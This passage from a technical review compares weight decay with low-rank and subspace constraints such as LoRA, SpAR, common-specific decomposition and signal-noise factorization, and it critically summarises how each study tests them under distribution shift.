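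The rank limit and decay therefore restrict the same matrix in similar ways. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* considers the case where full fine-tuning with the nuclear-norm penalty already has a best solution of rank r or less. The rank limit still allows that solution, so a strong enough penalty makes the limit redundant in this case.

In *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021) trained networks from scratch with most weight matrices replaced by products UVᵀ. They tested which penalty works better: ordinary decay on U and V, or Frobenius decay, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the product.

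For a single number w = ab, ordinary decay pulls a towards zero with force λa, while Frobenius decay pulls it with force λab², which shrinks much faster as a and b shrink together. Frobenius decay therefore makes weak directions smaller without eliminating them, like an L2 penalty on a single matrix. When Khodak and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with ordinary decay, half the sum of the factors' squared norms stayed close to the nuclear norm of the product throughout training, as the theory predicts.

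Frobenius decay gave better accuracy than ordinary decay. With a wide ResNet reduced to 6.7% of its original parameters, test error on CIFAR-10 was 3.9% with Frobenius decay and 5.3% with ordinary decay, compared with 3.2% for the full network. Frobenius decay also helped when the factors were large enough to impose no rank limit. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.8% with Frobenius decay, 70.6% with ordinary decay and 70.3% for the network without factors.

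The networks contain normalisation layers, and Khodak and colleagues favour the explanation that Frobenius decay keeps the effective learning rate higher. Another interpretation is that pushing the rank down further did harm. In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained without any decay but rescaled the matrices at every step to match the norms from the Frobenius run. Training loss and accuracy closely followed those of that run. None of these tests involved a domain shift, so they don't show how either penalty behaves after one.

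Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested models outside the domain they were fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming examples, then measured its accuracy on questions about common sense and school science. With weight decay, the model learned and forgot about as much as it did under plain fine-tuning. LoRA with rank 256 learned as much programming and forgot less, while LoRA with rank 16 learned less and forgot the least.

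The benefit of LoRA over full fine-tuning depended on the task. After training on programming data, average accuracy on the unrelated questions was 50.9% for LoRA with rank 64 and 41.4% for full fine-tuning. After 16 passes through a set of mathematics problems, it was 56.7% for LoRA with rank 256 and 55.9% for full fine-tuning. In the mathematics case, full fine-tuning gave the better balance between learning and forgetting.

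This is not quite a fair test of L2 regularisation, because LoRA's natural rival is L2-SP, not decay towards zero.

The strength of the decay is also hard to judge, because it depends on whether the software multiplies λ by the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues used λ = 0.00005 and 0.0001. With the larger value and a learning rate of 0.00005, an AdamW-style update that multiplies the two would shrink an unused weight by 0.005% over 10,000 steps. Without that multiplication, the weight would shrink by 63%, which would help explain why the models with decay got worse in the longest runs.

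The study has no run that combines LoRA with weight decay. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) comes closer by comparing LoRA with and without an added penalty. The penalty improved the balance between learning mathematics and keeping earlier abilities, so the rank limit did not make the penalty redundant. Unlike ordinary weight decay, however, the method uses data that represent the model's earlier abilities, and including more such datasets reduced forgetting further.

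### Removing directions where the inputs have shifted

A constraint can also use information about the shift itself. Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, use unlabelled inputs from the new distribution to adjust the last layer of a regression network. They assume that the relation between input and label has not changed. Their method, SpAR (Spectral Adapted Regressor), has four steps:

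1. Compute the network's features for the training inputs and the new inputs, and fit the last-layer weights to the training labels by least squares.
2. Find the perpendicular directions along which the new features vary.
3. For each direction, estimate the error V that label noise would cause if the direction stays, and the error B from removing it. The true weights are unknown, so the estimate of B uses the fitted ones.
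4. Remove the direction from the weights if B is at most cV, where c is a chosen constant. Eyre and colleagues use a setting that makes c about 10.8.

V is large when a direction varied little in training and varies a lot in the new data, which Eyre and colleagues call spectral inflation. But B and V are both proportional to the variance of the new inputs along the direction, so this variance cancels when SpAR compares them. The comparison is therefore a significance test, and SpAR removes a direction unless its fitted weight is more than about 3.3 standard errors from zero. The new inputs determine which directions SpAR tests, but the amount of inflation does not affect the result of each test.

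This test is biased towards removal. If a direction's true weight is twice its standard error, removing the direction makes its expected error four times as large as keeping it, yet SpAR would remove it about 90% of the time.

Eyre and colleagues first tried SpAR on two artificial features. The first feature's variance fell from 5 in training to 1 in testing, while the second's rose from 0.00001 to 40. Ordinary least squares had a total squared error of about 2.5 million. SpAR reduced this to 2.8 when the label depended almost entirely on the first feature. When the label depended almost entirely on the second, the error was still about 159,000, because SpAR had removed that feature.

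An L2 penalty would have done about as well as SpAR's projection. With λ = 0.01, ridge regression keeps 99.8% of the first weight and 0.1% of the second. The error from noise in the second weight then falls about a millionfold, to roughly 2.5. The experiment compares SpAR with least squares and principal component regression but not with ridge regression, so it doesn't show that projection adds anything to an L2 penalty.

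SpAR's gains on real data were small. When predicting the reaction times of video game players from unfamiliar leagues, it reduced the worst-group error from 8.93 to 8.32. After Eyre and colleagues tuned the original network, it reduced the error only from 8.31 to 8.19. When predicting wealth from satellite images, it raised the worst-group correlation between predictions and true values from 0.50 to 0.51. Both improvements were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

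Another test of SpAR used images of clothing in which colour predicts the angle of rotation during training, but the relation reverses afterwards. SpAR reduced the error only from 0.155 to 0.154. The reversal violates the assumption that the relation stays the same. Because colour is a useful cue in training, its weight is probably well determined and passes the significance test. Like weight decay, SpAR mainly removes what the training data support weakly.

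### Separating shared from domain-specific directions

Comparing training domains can show that a cue is unreliable even when it predicts the label well in the pooled data. Suppose separate linear classifiers for two hospitals have weights (1, 2) and (1, −1) on a core feature and a cue. Their average, (1, 0.5), still uses the cue, and shrinking both weights by the same factor would not change any decision. But the two classifiers differ by (0, 3), which lies entirely in the cue's direction. Removing that direction from the average leaves (1, 0), which uses only the core feature.

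Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, extend this idea to many domains. They write the classifier for domain i as

wᵢ = w_c + W_s γᵢ.

All domains share the vector w_c. The k columns of W_s are the directions in which domains differ, and γᵢ contains domain i's coefficient for each direction. After training, W_s and γᵢ are discarded, leaving only w_c.

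The shared part must be perpendicular to W_s, because otherwise the split is not unique. In the hospital example, the two classifiers are (1, 2) and (1, −1). For any number c, each can be written as the shared part (1, c) plus its own multiple of the cue direction (0, 1). Only c = 0 makes the shared part perpendicular to the cue.

In neural networks, Piratla and colleagues apply the decomposition only to the last layer. Their training loss is the sum of the domain-specific classifiers' loss, the shared classifier's loss and a penalty that encourages w_c and W_s to be perpendicular. The table shows percentage accuracy on new domains.

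| Task | Training domains | Ordinary training | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 25 writers | 74.5 | 77.6 |
| Devanagari characters | 76 writers | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| Nepali characters | 27 writers | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| Spoken words | 50 speakers | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Spoken words | 1,000 speakers | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Rotated clothing images | 5 angles | 76.5 | 78.9 |

For the clothing images, accuracy at familiar angles rose only from 89.5% to 89.7%, so that increase probably can't explain the whole gain at new angles.

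With 76 writers, the two losses alone gave 85.8% accuracy, barely better than ordinary training, and adding the perpendicularity penalty raised it to 87.3%. Accuracy also depended on k, the number of domain-specific directions. With 50 speakers, it was highest (74.1%) at k = 1 and fell to 72.3% at k = 24, slightly below ordinary training. In theory, a larger k removes more domain-specific directions but makes the estimate of the shared part noisier.

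The method requires domain labels, and it can identify a cue only if the cue's weight in the classifier differs between training domains. If the classifier were (1, 2) for both hospitals, the difference would be zero and the method would treat the cue as shared. Piratla and colleagues do not report varying weight decay, so their results show a gain over ordinary training but not how that gain depends on λ.

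*Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yan, Wang et al., 2024) separates what a model already knows from what it learns in fine-tuning. The task is to detect AI-generated images, including those made by methods not seen in training. The method splits attention matrices in CLIP by their singular values, freezes the part with the r largest and trains the rest. If a matrix is diag(4, 1) and r is 1, the 4 stays fixed and training can change only the part that starts as 1. LoRA's update has no such constraint, so it can interfere with the strongest pretrained directions.

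Two penalties keep the frozen and trained parts apart. One encourages the singular directions to stay perpendicular. The other keeps the sum of squared singular values close to its pretrained value. This second penalty controls the same quantity as an L2 penalty but doesn't push that quantity towards zero.

Yan and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary detectors to low-rank features. In one detector, two directions captured nearly all the variation in the features. But a network that has to separate only two classes tends to compress its features in this way, so low rank may accompany the failure without causing it. Yan and colleagues also report that their method generalises better to unseen fakes than full fine-tuning or LoRA. This compares ways of restricting an update, so it doesn't test what such a restriction adds to weight decay.

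### Moving noise away from the class directions

The most direct test of a subspace penalty together with L2 regularisation comes from Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*. Their penalty acts on the features in the last layer before the output. It treats the directions of the class averages as signal and variation within each class as noise, and it penalises noise along the signal directions:

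Σ p_c² μ_cᵀ N μ_c, over all classes c.

Here p_c is the share of examples in class c, μ_c is the average feature vector of that class, and N is the within-class covariance matrix. Suppose two equally common classes have averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the variance within classes is 0.2 along the first axis and 3 along the second. The penalty is then 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1. The large variance along the second axis adds nothing, because it doesn't make the classes harder to tell apart.

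An L2 penalty doesn't distinguish between directions in this way. The new penalty does, but it doesn't identify misleading cues. If a background always appears with one class in training, it shifts that class's average, so the penalty treats it as signal.

Kirti and Zylberberg trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with L2 alone, the new penalty alone, both and neither. Validation accuracy was 71.6% with the new penalty alone, 72.2% with L2 alone and 73.0% with both. Adding the new penalty to L2 therefore gained only 0.8 points, about as much as the results varied between the three runs. The combination also had the highest test accuracy, and the new penalty alone did better than no penalty.

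They also trained networks on images with mild random changes in brightness, contrast and colour, then tested them on stronger changes. Networks with no penalty lost the most accuracy, and networks with both penalties lost the least. This supports the idea that the two penalties complement each other under a shift, although the test changes were only stronger versions of those in training. When they trained on strong changes and tested on mild ones, all the networks lost only about 1 to 2% in accuracy.

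The gain was larger on BloodMNIST, a set of 17,092 microscope images of eight types of blood cell. Kirti and Zylberberg applied 11 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, accuracy was 61.03% with both penalties and 57.93% with L2 alone. On clean images, L2 alone was slightly more accurate, at 97.81% compared with 97.43% for both penalties.

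Every network in this experiment had an L2 penalty, so it includes only two of the four combinations. The L2 penalty was also extremely weak. Kirti and Zylberberg chose λ by accuracy on clean validation images, which led them to 0.000001, the lowest value they tried. Under SGD or AdamW at their learning rate, this would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.01% over the whole run. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing the new penalty with no penalty, and a larger λ might have given some of the same gain on corrupted images.

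### Removing the noise after training

Kirti and Zylberberg then tested whether they could remove the effect of the corruptions from the trained networks' features. They subtracted each image's clean features from its corrupted ones, then found the directions in which these differences varied most. They removed these directions from the features of corrupted test images and passed the result to the original classifier.

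With L2 alone, 61% of the variation caused by the corruptions lay along the signal directions. Adding the new penalty reduced this to 16%. The effective rank of the variation rose from 11 to 25, so this is another case where robustness did not come from lower rank.

Removing ten directions raised the accuracy of networks with both penalties from 60.9% to 69.3%. In networks with L2 alone, removing directions lowered accuracy because those directions also carried information about the cell type. Explicit projection can therefore lower accuracy unless training has first separated noise from signal.

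The projection also needs more information than training does. Kirti and Zylberberg estimated the directions from validation images with the same 11 corruptions applied. The directions were largely specific to each kind of corruption, so an engineer would have to know in advance which kind to expect. All the corruptions were synthetic, and all the networks were ResNet-18s. During training, the method is a soft penalty rather than a constraint that removes directions exactly.

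The same study also tested a penalty that encourages the class averages to be perpendicular to each other. On CIFAR-100, this penalty produced an even higher score on the study's own measure of separation between signal and noise, but it lowered accuracy. This makes the explanation less certain, since better separation by that measure is evidently not enough to improve accuracy.

### Experiments with all four combinations

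Of this section's studies that test a subspace method on shifted data, only the CIFAR-100 experiment clearly includes all four combinations of the method and ordinary L2 regularisation (neither, each alone, and both). Two earlier experiments come close to including all four, and their results differ.

On Decoy MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues' strictest constraint method worked about equally well with and without weight decay, and no value of λ could replace the masks.

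On Waterbirds, Wen and colleagues found that combining the two feature penalties worked only slightly better than using either one alone. On CelebA, neither penalty helped alone, but the combination did. The benefit of combining them can therefore depend on the dataset.

A more decisive experiment would tune λ separately with and without the constraint, because the best value may differ. If researchers tuned λ only without the constraint, they could mistake a badly chosen λ for a conflict between weight decay and the constraint. They would also need a control that removes the same number of random directions. In Rajput's test on MNIST, even a penalty aimed at the wrong directions improved accuracy, so an improvement over an unconstrained network doesn't prove that the constraint targets the right directions.
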